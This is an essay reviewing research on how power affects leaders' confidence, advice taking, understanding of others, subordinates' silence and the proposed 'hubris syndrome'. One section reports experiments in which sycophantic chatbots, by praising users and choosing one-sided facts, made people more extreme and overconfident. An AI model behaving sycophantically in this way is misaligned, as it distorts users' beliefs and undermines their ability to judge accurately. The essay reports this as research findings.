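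Most of the difference also came from the judges' ratings rather than the participants' own. People with power rated their knowledge only 0.19 points higher than people without power did, while the judges rated the powerful group's explanations 0.32 points lower. Feeling powerful may simply have made people put less work into their explanations.

### Why failure may not teach a leader much

Failures should make an overconfident leader more careful, but only if he thinks he was responsible for them. In *Power Increases the Self-Serving Bias*, Lammers and Burgmer (2018) asked people to recall a success or a failure that involved several people, and to rate who had contributed more to it, from 1 (others) to 7 (themselves). In one experiment, 199 participants also recalled having or lacking power over someone before giving this rating. Those who recalled having power took more responsibility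 for successes (4.3) than for failures (3.5), while those who recalled lacking power rated their responsibility for the two similarly (4.0 and 3.8).

Lammers and Burgmer also found, in two surveys of 300 and 451 people, that those who generally felt powerful showed more of this bias. The effect was small, accounting for 1% to 2% of the variation in people's answers. The source of the bias also differed between the surveys. People who felt powerful claimed more credit for success in the smaller survey and accepted less blame for failure in the larger one.

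A leader who blames others for accidents or takes credit whenever a release goes well could stay overconfident about rare harms. Blaming others leaves him no reason to doubt his own judgment, and taking credit makes him more confident with each success in a long run that luck could easily have produced.

### How to measure whether someone takes advice

Researchers who study advice usually ask participants for an estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise their own. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the adviser as a share of the distance between the two:

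weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose a leader first puts the chance of failure at 2%, an adviser says 10%, and the leader settles on 4%. She has moved 2 of a possible 8 percentage points, so the weight is 0.25. Her estimate is below the 5% threshold, so she goes ahead with the release. If she had given the adviser's opinion the same weight as her own (0.5), she would have reached 6% and stopped it. Any weight above 0.375 would have taken her past the threshold.

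Weighting both estimates equally is sensible when neither person is clearly better informed, because their errors often partly cancel. If the true chance is 7%, the leader's first estimate of 2% is 5 points too low and the adviser's estimate of 10% is 3 points too high, but their average of 6% is only 1 point off. If both err in the same direction, averaging is still no worse than picking one of the two estimates at random.

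Most people move less than halfway toward the advice they receive, whether or not they have power. An average weight can also hide uneven behaviour, because people often either ignore a piece of advice or adopt it completely. A leader with an average weight of 0.25 might ignore three warnings and fully accept the fourth.

### Power and the weight of advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) gives reasons why power might make people either less or more open to advice. Powerful people depend less on others and may feel less need for their opinions. But they also tend to focus on whatever serves their goals, so they might take more advice when it would help them get the right answer.

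The researchers first surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school. Participants rated their power at work, including their say over pay and hiring, and about four co-workers each rated how open they were to other people's input. Participants with more power were rated slightly less open, but the correlation (−0.09) was too small to distinguish from chance. It became slightly stronger (a standardised coefficient of −0.12) and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the participant's sex, how long the co-workers had known the participant and whether they considered the participant a good leader. The survey did not include the opinions of subordinates, who would know best how a boss treats advice from below.

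See and colleagues found clearer evidence in an online experiment with 254 adults, who estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Participants then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had eaten recently, and rated their confidence in their estimates. They then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the control group and 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power. They also rated their confidence higher, at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the control group and 3.9 for the powerless group. The control group behaved much like the powerless group, so the difference here came mostly from having power.

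The adviser's figures in that experiment were the correct answers, rounded to the nearest dollar, so ignoring them was bound to reduce accuracy. For a fairer test, See and colleagues had 126 students estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities and gave them real estimates from earlier students, some good and some bad. Students with power gave this advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for students without power. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for students without power. Chance alone would produce a gap in accuracy this large about 9% of the time.

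Even if the gap in accuracy is real, the weight of advice probably explains only part of it. A difference of 0.06 in weight moves the final estimate by 6% of the distance between the student's first estimate and the adviser's. That distance would have to average about $21,000 to produce a gap of $1,267, assuming that power reduced the weight equally at every distance. In an earlier study, other students' first estimates on the same task were only about $9,100 from the truth on average. So some of the gap probably existed by chance before anyone received advice. The experiment shows that people with power used advice less, but it is poor evidence of how much less accurate this made them.

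Tost, Gino and Larrick found a far larger effect with a very similar writing task in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012). In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weight from photographs and could earn a dollar for each close guess. Students who had recalled having power completely ignored the advice they were given in 66% of their judgments, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% among those who had recalled lacking power.

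People who felt powerless replaced their own guess with the adviser's 38% of the time, compared with 8% in the control group. Comparing powerful with powerless people therefore exaggerates the effect of power, as it does with risk-taking.

Tost and colleagues then varied the adviser's ability. In one experiment, the adviser either had or had not practised the task with feedback. In another, the adviser's past performance had been either average or in the top 5%.

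| Advice ignored completely | With power | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Unpractised adviser | 68% | 23% |
| Practised adviser | 76% | 9% |
| Average performer | 53% | 31% |
| Top 5% performer | 56% | 7% |

People who felt powerless listened more to better advisers than to worse ones, but people who felt powerful did not. This would be the most worrying result for someone deciding about a dangerous technology, because they would give a specialist's warning no more weight than a stranger's guess.

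In Tost and colleagues' experiment with practised and unpractised advisers, which also used jars of coins, people gave advice an average weight of 0.14 with power and 0.63 without. That difference is about 1.4 times the typical spread of individual scores, compared with about 0.4 times in See and colleagues' coin experiment. In the release example, See and colleagues' weights would give final estimates of 3.5% with power and 4.2% without, so the leader would go ahead in both cases. Tost and colleagues' weights would give 3.1% and 7.0%, so only a leader with power would go ahead.

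The smaller effect is more believable because a few minutes of writing rarely changes behaviour as much as Tost and colleagues report. The large effects of the same task on golf and darts almost vanished when Cusack and colleagues repeated the work. Harvard has also found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she disputes. That doesn't show that these experiments are flawed, but it is a reason not to rely on them until they have been independently repeated.

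### Confidence or competition?

See and colleagues think powerful people take less advice because they are more confident in their first estimate and so see less reason to change it. Adjusting for confidence removed about half of the link between power and taking less advice in the tuition experiment, but only about an eighth in the coin experiment. Confidence therefore explains part of the link, though perhaps not most of it. Mood and perspective-taking (trying to work out what other people see and think) did not explain the link in the studies that measured them.

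Tost and colleagues propose that powerful people become more confident because they feel competitive with expert advisers. An expert has some power over anyone who needs her knowledge, so a powerful person may treat her advice as a challenge and become more certain of being right. In their third experiment, when the advice came from a top performer, participants with power scored 5.7 out of 7 for competitiveness, compared with 4.3 for participants without power. When the adviser was average, the two groups hardly differed. But participants rated their competitiveness after they had accepted or rejected the advice, so they may have felt competitive because they had just overruled an expert.

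The fourth experiment dealt with this problem by creating the rivalry. All 202 participants recalled having power, then learned they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored experts about as often as average performers (39% and 37% of the time). Those who expected to cooperate ignored experts 15% of the time and average performers 36%. Expecting to cooperate evidently made people more willing to listen to experts. But everyone in the experiment had recalled having power, so the result does not show that power creates rivalry, and people without power might have reacted the same way.

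### When a leader is right to ignore advice

A leader may give advice little weight because she knows more than the adviser. Suppose that their errors are independent and that neither consistently guesses too high or too low. The best weight for the advice is then *L*² ÷ (*L*² + *A*²), where *L* is the leader's typical error and *A* is the adviser's. That weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, if the adviser's errors are typically twice as large. The weight of 0.19 that powerful people gave to advice in See and colleagues' experiments would be about right for a leader who is twice as accurate as her adviser.

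Some leaders know much more than their advisers about some questions, as a chief executive may about her company's finances or negotiations. The survey of future business students cannot rule this out, because people with authority over pay and hiring may also have had better judgment than their co-workers. In a smaller study of 63 students, See and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of each person's first estimates, and those who generally felt powerful still gave advice less weight. That answers part of the objection, but people who feel powerful may also differ in other ways that the researchers did not measure.

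The experiments with random assignment provide better evidence on this question. In See and colleagues' coin experiment and the first experiment by Tost and colleagues, participants made their initial estimates before they wrote about power, so the writing could not have improved those estimates. People who then felt powerful trusted their estimates more without better reason. The die-rolling task rules out inside knowledge even more clearly, because nobody has any about a fair die.

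These experiments can't establish whether trusting their own judgment hurts real leaders more often than it helps them. An experienced official may have earned some of her confidence, and her advisers may have interests of their own. The question is whether her confidence depends on how well she knows the subject. Expertise in raising money, for instance, is no reason to discount an engineer's estimate of how often a safety system fails.

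### Which findings have other researchers repeated?

The finding that power makes people less open to advice has the best evidence of independent replication, because two teams with no members in common found it in several experiments. But they published within months of each other and used the same kind of priming, so a flaw in that method would affect both. The claim that powerful people treat experts and novices alike comes from one team.

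Support for the other effects is weaker. Fast, Sivanathan and Galinsky worked on both the experiments on illusory control and the experiments on overconfident decisions, so neither set is an independent check on the other. Körner, Schütz and Petersen, who had no part in that work, found overconfidence only in an unplanned comparison, and that result has another plausible explanation.

All the advice experiments also made listening unusually easy, because each participant received a complete and honest answer on a screen from a stranger who risked nothing by giving it.

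## Do powerful people understand others less well, and do others tell them less?

Power may not make people worse at understanding others. The best-known experiments suggested that it does, but larger studies failed to reproduce the results of two of them, and other experiments found that people with power read others more accurately. Even if power doesn't affect a leader's own thinking, the leader could still misjudge a danger because subordinates hide bad news or flatter. Fewer researchers have studied silence and flattery, but some of their evidence comes from real chief executives.

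### The letter on the forehead

Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) tested whether power weakens perspective-taking in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. In their best-known experiment, 57 students recalled either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, then drew a capital E on their foreheads. An E that reads correctly to the person drawing it looks backwards to anyone facing them. Among students who had recalled having power, 33% drew the E this way, compared with 12% of those who had recalled lacking it.

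Only about a dozen students drew the letter so that it read correctly to themselves. If three students in the powerful group had drawn it the other way, the gap would have roughly halved. The test also measures what people do without thinking, so it doesn't show what they can do when they try.

In another experiment, participants read that they and a colleague had eaten badly at a restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend, and that the colleague had then emailed the friend to say the meal was marvellous. Participants knew the email was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would see the sarcasm. On a scale where higher numbers meant the friend would find the email more sincere, they averaged 3.74, compared with 4.84 for those who had recalled lacking power. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard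 deviations, but only 42 students took part.

In a further experiment, participants named the emotions in photographs of faces. Those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a control group.

The error in the email experiment could easily distort a risk judgment. Suppose an executive knows that her company's product is unreliable in certain conditions. If she assumes customers know this too, she will expect them to avoid those conditions and will underestimate the chance of an accident, even if she cares about them.

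### What the replications repeated

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people from 20 groups of students in the United States and Canada and from an online sample. This time the answers were almost the same, 3.75 with power and 3.80 without. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, which does not overlap with the original experiment's interval of 0.12 to 1.41.

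The students with power answered almost exactly as those in the 2006 study had. Those without power answered differently; the 2006 group had credited the friend with much less insight into the joke. Each of the original groups had about 20 people, so a few unusual answers could have produced the 2006 result.

Participants did this task as one of several in a session of about half an hour, and some may have been bored. But they were evidently paying enough attention to show a very strong Stroop effect, meaning that they took longer to identify a word's colour when the word named a different colour. Ebersole and colleagues also checked whether people who wrote longer essays about power showed the expected effect, and found no sign of it.

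*Many Labs 3* did not repeat the drawing test or the test with faces. It also used the same writing task as the original study to make people feel powerful, and power priming is unreliable. The result is strong evidence that writing about power does not change how people interpret this email, but weaker evidence that holding an office for years does not impair perspective-taking.

*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, a 2017 conference poster by Robert Calin-Jageman and Lauren Kasprzyk, describes one close repetition of the drawing test in person and looser versions online with American and British participants. The online Americans leaned in the predicted direction, but the other groups did not. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

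An odds ratio compares how often something happens in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the groups are compared the other way round, and both figures are well outside the new interval. The new results are still compatible with a smaller effect. If 12% of people without power draw the letter for themselves, up to about 20% of people with power might do so.

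Neither replication found the effect that made the original paper famous. The poster deserves less weight than *Many Labs 3* because it is a short summary that did not go through a journal's full review.

### The brain-stimulation study

The claim that power damages the brain rests largely on a study of how people's brains respond when they watch a hand squeeze a ball. When a person watches someone else move, parts of their brain that would produce the same movement become more active. Psychologists call this motor resonance, and some think it helps people understand one another.

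Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), tested whether power weakens motor resonance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power, about someone having power over them, or about the previous day. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the scalp to activate the brain area that controls movement. The size of the resulting muscle twitch shows how excitable that area is. Participants who had written about having power showed less motor resonance than those who had written about lacking power.

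Newspapers and magazines made much stronger claims about this. The Week's *Having power hurts your brain* said that being in power "actually damages your brain". It also reported that participants did not mirror more when Obhi explained mirroring to them and asked them to try. That would suggest people do not choose how much to mirror, but an automatic response can change for a few minutes without any brain damage.

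The study could not have shown brain damage. Participants were randomly assigned to write about power, so the groups' brains should have been much alike beforehand, and writing a short essay does not injure the brain. Obhi himself told the Rubin Museum that the technique gives a momentary readout of excitability. Discover's *Power Doesn't Cause Brain Damage* notes that none of the research behind the headline contains evidence of damage.

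The finding is also uncertain. The study was small, and The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported that scientists wanted it repeated with more people. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) describes five experiments on a related response. Participants had to move a particular finger when a number appeared on a screen, while a hand on the screen moved the same finger or a different one. People respond faster when the movements match, and the size of that advantage shows how strongly they imitate without meaning to.

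Three of the experiments varied the status or apparent competence of the person on the screen, one gave participants power in a card game, and one used the writing task. None changed how much people imitated, and in all five the statistical analysis favoured no effect. These experiments measured reaction times rather than brain excitability, so they do not directly replicate the original study. *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?* describes a later study by Obhi and a colleague that agrees with the original. People with more Instagram followers than accounts they followed showed less motor resonance than people with fewer. But the study did not assign followers at random, and popularity on Instagram is closer to status than to power.

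Even if the effect were reliable, we could infer little from it about how well a leader judges harm. Someone whose motor cortex responds weakly to a hand shown on a screen may still fully understand that a faulty product could injure people.

### Evidence that power helps

In 2009, Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall published four experiments with contrary results. In the first, 76 people took either a powerful or a subordinate role. In the second, 134 people completed words that brought power, powerlessness or neither to mind. In the third, 96 people did the writing task or were in a control group. The researchers then tested how accurately participants judged other people, for instance from videos of real interactions. In each case, people with high power did better than those with low power. They also felt more respected and proud, which partly explained the difference.

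The 2009 writing experiment especially seems to contradict Galinsky and colleagues, because it used their method and the same test of recognising emotions in faces. But both results could be right if feeling powerless impairs the reading of faces even more than feeling powerful does. Galinsky and colleagues found that people who had recalled having power did worse than a control group, while the 2009 experiment found that such people did better than those who had recalled lacking power.

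*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013) lists 16 results on power and the understanding of others. Power improved understanding in five, reduced it in six and made no reliable difference in five. Two papers, one by Galinsky and colleagues and one by Schmid Mast and colleagues, account for three of the negative results and three of the positive ones. Without them, three results would be negative and two positive, with most of the remaining results showing no clear effect or an effect in only one sex.

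Bombari and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the tests require different skills. Recognising an expression may depend on mirroring, an automatic inner imitation of the other person, while the drawing test requires mentalizing, or reasoning about what someone else can see. Power might strengthen one and weaken the other. This could explain why the drawing test and the videos gave different results, but not why two experiments with the same photographs did. They suggest that those two experiments differed because the writing task lets people dwell on different things. Someone who remembers the circumstances of an event may then reason about other people, while someone who remembers how it felt may respond more to their expressions.

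*Power and Social Information Processing*, a later review by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, describes a meta-analysis that found no overall effect of power on how accurately people infer others' feelings or traits. Powerful people did remember more about others. The review suggests that they may store this information because it could be useful later.

How people view their power seems to matter more than how much they have. In the fourth of the 2009 experiments, 157 people identified with an empathic, egoistic or neutral style of leadership, and those with the empathic style judged others more accurately than those with the egoistic one. Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude that people who see power as a responsibility understand others better than those who see it as an opportunity. Similarly, Anderson and Galinsky found that feeling responsible weakened the link between power and risk-taking.

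Selection could also hide a harmful effect of power. According to the review, outgoing people who recognise emotions well are more likely to emerge as leaders. If power then made them somewhat worse at it, they might still be as good as their staff, and a comparison of the two groups would show no difference.

### People the leader never meets

Most of these experiments concern someone in the same room or on a screen. A person who decides about a dangerous product may never meet the people it could harm, so she has to imagine their situation, and skill at reading faces will not help her much.

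The review by Schmid Mast and colleagues also cites less reassuring experiments, in which powerful people relied more on their own traits and moods when judging others. In one, people prone to dishonesty saw more of it in others after the researchers had made them feel powerful. A leader who enjoys risk may likewise assume that the public would accept a danger as readily as he does, and so treat an unwanted risk as if people had agreed to it.

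They also cite evidence that powerful people tend to see others as less human when making drastic decisions about them. A leader who did this could repeat the mistake in the release example, where the leader knew the odds but counted only half of the loss. But many of the experiments behind these claims used priming, as the failed ones did, and they too need to be repeated independently before anyone applies their results to leaders.

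### What subordinates keep back

An experiment by Hall and colleagues, listed by Bombari and colleagues, points to an explanation other than insensitivity. People in a powerful role were worse at reading their partners' signals, but this was because the partners in the subordinate role sent more ambiguous ones.

Subordinates may be vague with a manager who controls their pay and promotion because he punishes people who bring bad news, or because they fear he will. They may also assume he already knows, or soften a warning until it no longer sounds like one. Each layer of management the message passes through can soften it further.

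Such silence can mislead even a leader who reasons perfectly. Suppose that 10% of a company's products have a serious fault before release, and that the engineers notice 80% of such faults. If they report 90% of the faults they notice, the leader hears about 72% of all serious faults. When she hears nothing, the chance that a fault is present is therefore about 3%:

(0.10 × 0.28) ÷ (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

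But suppose the engineers are afraid and report only a quarter of what they notice. She then hears about only 20% of serious faults, and the chance of a fault when she hears nothing is about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

If she believes her staff speak freely, she will put the risk at 3% and release a product she would have stopped had she put it at 8%. She makes this mistake without having become bolder, more confident or less caring. She could correct her estimate if she knew how often her engineers stay silent, but she learns of the warnings they withheld only after something goes wrong, if at all.

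In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick studied how leaders produce such silence. They put people into teams with a leader and used the writing task to make some of the leaders feel powerful. Those leaders talked more. Their teammates saw them as less open and communicated less freely, and the teams performed worse. Others did not give way in the same way when the person who felt powerful had no formal authority over the group.

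This case is mixed because both the leader's behaviour and the team's changed. It suggests that positional power and the sense of power do more harm together than either does alone, since people defer to someone in a formal position and a leader who feels powerful takes up more of the talking time. The study has the same weaknesses as these researchers' experiments on advice, so it too needs independent replication.

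Even a leader who gives advice its proper weight will misjudge a risk if her advisers have adjusted their estimates to suit her. Suppose she puts the chance of failure at 3%, and five managers who privately believe it is 8% tell her that 3% sounds right. She may count their answers as five independent confirmations, although they have only repeated her own estimate.

### Flattery and failing strategies

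For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed large and medium-sized American companies about how often colleagues praised the chief executive or expressed agreement with his opinions, including when they overstated that agreement. Chief executives who received more praise and agreement rated their own strategic judgment and leadership more highly. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly, and the poor results tended to last.

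This is some of the most relevant evidence on the question, because it concerns people in high office and decisions with real consequences. Park and his co-authors argued that chief executives attract more flattery than most people because they have high status and control things their colleagues want.

The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign which chief executives were flattered. A vain chief executive may reward people who praise him and drive away people who don't, so his high opinion of himself could cause the flattery as well as result from it. Some chief executives may also have had good reasons to keep a strategy that was doing badly at the time. The losses fell mainly on the companies and their investors, so the study does not show how flattery affects decisions about harm to the public.

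Flattery could affect those decisions by distorting how a leader weighs her own estimate against an expert's. The leader in the earlier example, who started at 2%, would have stopped the release if she had given her adviser's 10% the same weight as her own estimate. If years of praise had wrongly convinced her that her errors were typically half as large as the adviser's, sound reasoning from that belief would move her only a fifth of the way toward the adviser's estimate, to 3.6%, and she would go ahead.

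### Chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that flatter them, an experiment they could hardly run with chief executives and human flatterers. Computer scientists call a chatbot's tendency to praise and agree with its user "sycophancy."

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and saw it as unbiased, but thought the challenging one was biased. If leaders react to human advisers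 the same way, they may come to see the honest ones as partisan.

The chatbot made people more certain mainly by selecting one-sided facts, and they enjoyed it because it praised them. A chatbot or an adviser could therefore make someone overconfident without complimenting them, by mentioning only the evidence that supports their view.

Political questions often have no correct answer, so those experiments cannot show how far people's confidence departed from their accuracy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths addressed this by having 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. In the classic version of this puzzle, people see the sequence 2, 4, 6 and often guess that the rule is even numbers rising by two, when it is any three rising numbers. Someone who tests only sequences like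 8, 10, 12 will always hear that they fit, and will grow more certain of the wrong rule.

Batista and Griffiths found that ordinary chatbots kept people from discovering the rule and raised their confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be agreeable. Participants who instead saw examples drawn at random from those that fit the true rule discovered it about five times as often. A leader could be misled in the same way as the chatbot users if her staff reported every successful test of a safety system but few of its failures. Even if each report were true, she would become more confident in an estimate of the risk that is too low.

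The participants in these experiments were not leaders, and none of them decided whether to expose other people to danger. A chatbot that agreed with them was enough to make them overconfident, even without power. An experienced executive might discount a chatbot's praise more than they did, or might notice it less because people already agree with her all day.

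## Is hubris syndrome a real condition?

Some leaders may well become more arrogant and reckless in office, but nobody has shown that they develop a distinct psychiatric condition. The case for "hubris syndrome" depends mainly on judgments about famous politicians made by people who already knew how those politicians' decisions had turned out. Researchers have looked for more objective signs in leaders' speech, but the best-known study used the same judgments to decide which leaders were hubristic.

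David Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed the syndrome in the medical journal *Brain* in 2009. Owen had trained in neurology and was British foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979. They described a personality change that develops in office, especially after overwhelming success and years of power with few constraints. They expected it to fade once the leader lost power.

Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen (2016), in *The Psychopathology of Power*, point out that whether leaders change in this way is a separate question from whether the change counts as a disorder. A chief executive who comes to despise advice after ten years in charge endangers other people whether or not psychiatrists classify the change as a disorder.

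### The 14 signs

Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs of hubris syndrome. Nine overlap with signs of personality disorders in DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time. They called the other five unique because they had not found them in any existing diagnosis. *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Bushnell, 2014) gives the full list, which falls roughly into five groups.

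| Group | Signs | Overlap with DSM-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Glory and image | Sees the world as an arena for power and glory; acts to look good; cares too much about presentation; talks in a messianic way | All narcissistic |
| Confidence | Trusts own judgment too much and despises advice; feels almost all-powerful | Both narcissistic |
| Merging with the institution | Treats own interests as identical to the nation's or organisation's; uses the royal "we" or third person | Both "unique" |
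| A higher judge | Feels answerable to history or God rather than to colleagues or the public; is certain of vindication | Answering to history or God: narcissistic. Certainty of vindication: "unique" |
| Careless decisions | Loses contact with reality; is restless, reckless and impulsive; lets moral certainty override practicality and cost; neglects the details of policy, so that things go wrong | Loss of contact: antisocial. Neglect of detail: histrionic. The other two: "unique" |

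At least one of the "unique" signs, recklessness and impulsiveness, may not be unique. DSM-IV includes impulsivity and reckless disregard for safety among its criteria for antisocial personality disorder. Owen and Davidson matched those two criteria to a different sign, losing contact with reality, although the criteria fit recklessness and impulsiveness much better.

A leader qualifies for the diagnosis with at least three of the 14 signs, including at least one of the five "unique" ones. Of the 364 possible sets of three signs, 280 satisfy this rule. Two leaders could therefore both have the syndrome without sharing any signs. A leader who seeks glory, worries about his image and uses the royal "we" would qualify even if he took no unusual risks and listened carefully to his engineers.

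Ordinary leaders could also meet the rule quite easily. Suppose a biographer searching years of speeches and decisions has a 20% chance of finding each sign in a normal, confident leader, and the signs occur independently. About 47% of normal leaders would then qualify. If the chance were 10% per sign, about 13% would. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the signs probably don't occur independently, but they show that the share of leaders who qualify depends heavily on how strictly the biographer applies each sign.

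### Whom Owen and Davidson classed as cases

Owen and Davidson applied their criteria to the US presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. Jarrett (2009) reports in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?* that they judged Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair to have developed the syndrome, but not Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan or John Major. Among the presidents, they considered George W. Bush the only definite case. Their evidence included Thatcher's announcement that "we have become a grandmother" and Blair's remark that God, too, would judge his decision on Iraq.

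Owen excluded leaders who already had a psychiatric illness or personality disorder. In Owen (2010), *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, he explains that he also excluded anyone with a history of depression, because the manic phases of bipolar disorder are hard to recognise from biographies. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes how this applied to Theodore Roosevelt, who Owen thought had some hubristic traits but also bipolar disorder, and to Woodrow Wilson, who had a history of anxiety and depression. Owen considered Truman, Eisenhower, Ford and Reagan unaffected.

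Owen judged that Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had hubristic traits but not the syndrome. Roosevelt won his second term with 61% of the vote, and his party held 76 seats in the Senate. He then tried to add six judges to the Supreme Court, which had obstructed his programme, and the Senate rejected the plan by 70 votes to 20. Owen attributes the misjudgment partly to the death of Louis Howe, an adviser who used to tell Roosevelt bluntly when his ideas were stupid. Owen also thinks Roosevelt's sense of humour limited his hubris.

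These classifications don't fit the theory very well. Roosevelt had great success and served for 12 years, though the Court and the Senate did constrain him. Chamberlain was prime minister for only three years, while Attlee and Macmillan each served for more than six. Owen can attribute such exceptions to a leader's humour, character or frank advisers, but if he does so only after seeing who became hubristic, no set of cases could prove the theory wrong.

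There are also too few cases to separate the effects of success, tenure and weak constraints. Only one of the 18 presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to George W. Bush was a definite case. Owen thinks the Kosovo war brought on Blair's hubris and the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought on Bush's, so the strain of a crisis might explain a change that he attributes to power.

### Does it meet the usual standards for a diagnosis?

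In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze set out five steps for validating a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory study, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up and family study. Selten, a psychiatrist at Maastricht University, applied them to hubris syndrome in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* (2023). He found gaps, and his sympathy for the idea makes that finding more credible.

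He praises Owen and Davidson's clinical description but says some of the signs combine several symptoms. Instead of the list, he would require a marked change of personality after someone gains substantial power or achieves overwhelming success. The person must have become grandiose, and also irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or prone to act without planning. This definition is more relevant to risk because a leader who is merely vain would no longer qualify.

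In *Psychiatry and politicians*, the psychiatrist Gerald Russell (2011) suggests another definition, based on whether a person in power is behaving in a dysfunctional way that leads to unwise and risky decisions, to the detriment of the people he represents. This focuses on the harm, but if unwise decisions are part of the definition, the syndrome cannot explain why a leader made them.

The definitions also disagree about who can have it. Owen excludes leaders with an earlier personality disorder, while Selten would allow them both diagnoses.

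A psychiatrist needs medical facts to rule out other disorders, and leaders often hide them. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister who sent troops to Suez in 1956, had recurrent fevers after a failed operation and took pills combining an amphetamine with a barbiturate. John F. Kennedy kept his Addison's disease, a hormonal disorder, secret. Russell describes how Kennedy handled the Bay of Pigs invasion badly in April 1961, while several doctors were giving him uncoordinated treatments, including amphetamines and steroids. By the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a specialist had taken over his treatment, and Kennedy showed much better judgment. But he had also set up a committee whose advice he followed, so his health may not explain the improvement. When causes are this hard to separate in a well-documented case, a biographer will struggle to isolate the effect of power.

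Narcissistic personality disorder is the hardest disorder to tell apart from hubris syndrome, because the two share seven signs. Selten distinguishes them by age of onset, arguing that personality disorders begin in adolescence or early adulthood, while hubris syndrome generally begins much later. But Owen himself cites research in which only about half of the people diagnosed with narcissistic personality disorder still had it at follow-up, and some others developed it later. If narcissistic personality disorder can also come and go in adulthood, the timing of a leader's arrogance is a less reliable way to tell the two apart.

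Selten knows of no systematic follow-up study of affected leaders, but says that, anecdotally, they often continue to lack self-criticism. Owen thought that Bush's hubris cooled after the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan and seemed to abate in retirement, but that Blair seemed as hubristic three years after leaving office as he had been in office. If Owen was right about Blair, the syndrome did not fade as expected in one of its main cases.

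Selten considers family studies of little use, because great power usually comes to only one member of a family.

Laboratory evidence is thin as well. Owen points to an experiment on 35 people with Parkinson's disease. It found that patients who were given a placebo and told there was a 75% chance it was real medication released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. He suggests that the expectations that come with power might have a similar effect. In *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), Trevor Robbins proposes instead that the chronic stress of leadership depletes dopamine and other chemicals, which impairs decision-making. Both proposals might be true at different times or in different parts of the brain, but neither yet gives psychiatrists a way to identify an affected leader.

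### Judging leaders after the event

Owen and Davidson knew how each leader's main decisions had turned out. They cite Bush's appearance in front of a "mission accomplished" banner as the high point of his hubris, but the scene would look different if Iraq had soon become peaceful. One of the 14 signs requires things to have gone wrong, so a leader who neglected the details just as badly but got lucky could not show that sign.

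Most leaders who carelessly run a small risk of disaster will escape it, as in the release example. Biographers will look for hubris mainly in the unlucky few, although the others behaved the same way. Owen's business examples also have this problem. *Psychiatry and politicians* (Owen, 2011) calls for case studies of hubris at the oil company BP and the banks RBS and HBOS, all of which had already suffered a disaster or been rescued.

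A fairer test would use only documents from before the outcome and ask several people to rate each leader independently. Owen had personal contact with Blair between 1998 and 2003, which may have shown him things that biographies miss but also made him a less independent judge. Russell used Richard Nixon and David Lloyd George as his examples instead of Bush and Blair, whose decisions he considered too recent. But Owen and Davidson had not classed Nixon as a definite case, and Russell himself mentions Nixon's depression and heavy drinking, which make the diagnosis doubtful under Owen and Davidson's rules.

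Psychiatrists normally check whether they agree on a diagnosis by having several observers attend the same interview. Selten thinks leaders with hubris syndrome would almost never cooperate. He suggests recruiting successful young politicians and business people before they reach the top and following them for years. He also proposes that a group of experts follow heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. The study of young people would be more informative because it could show what they were like before they had much power.

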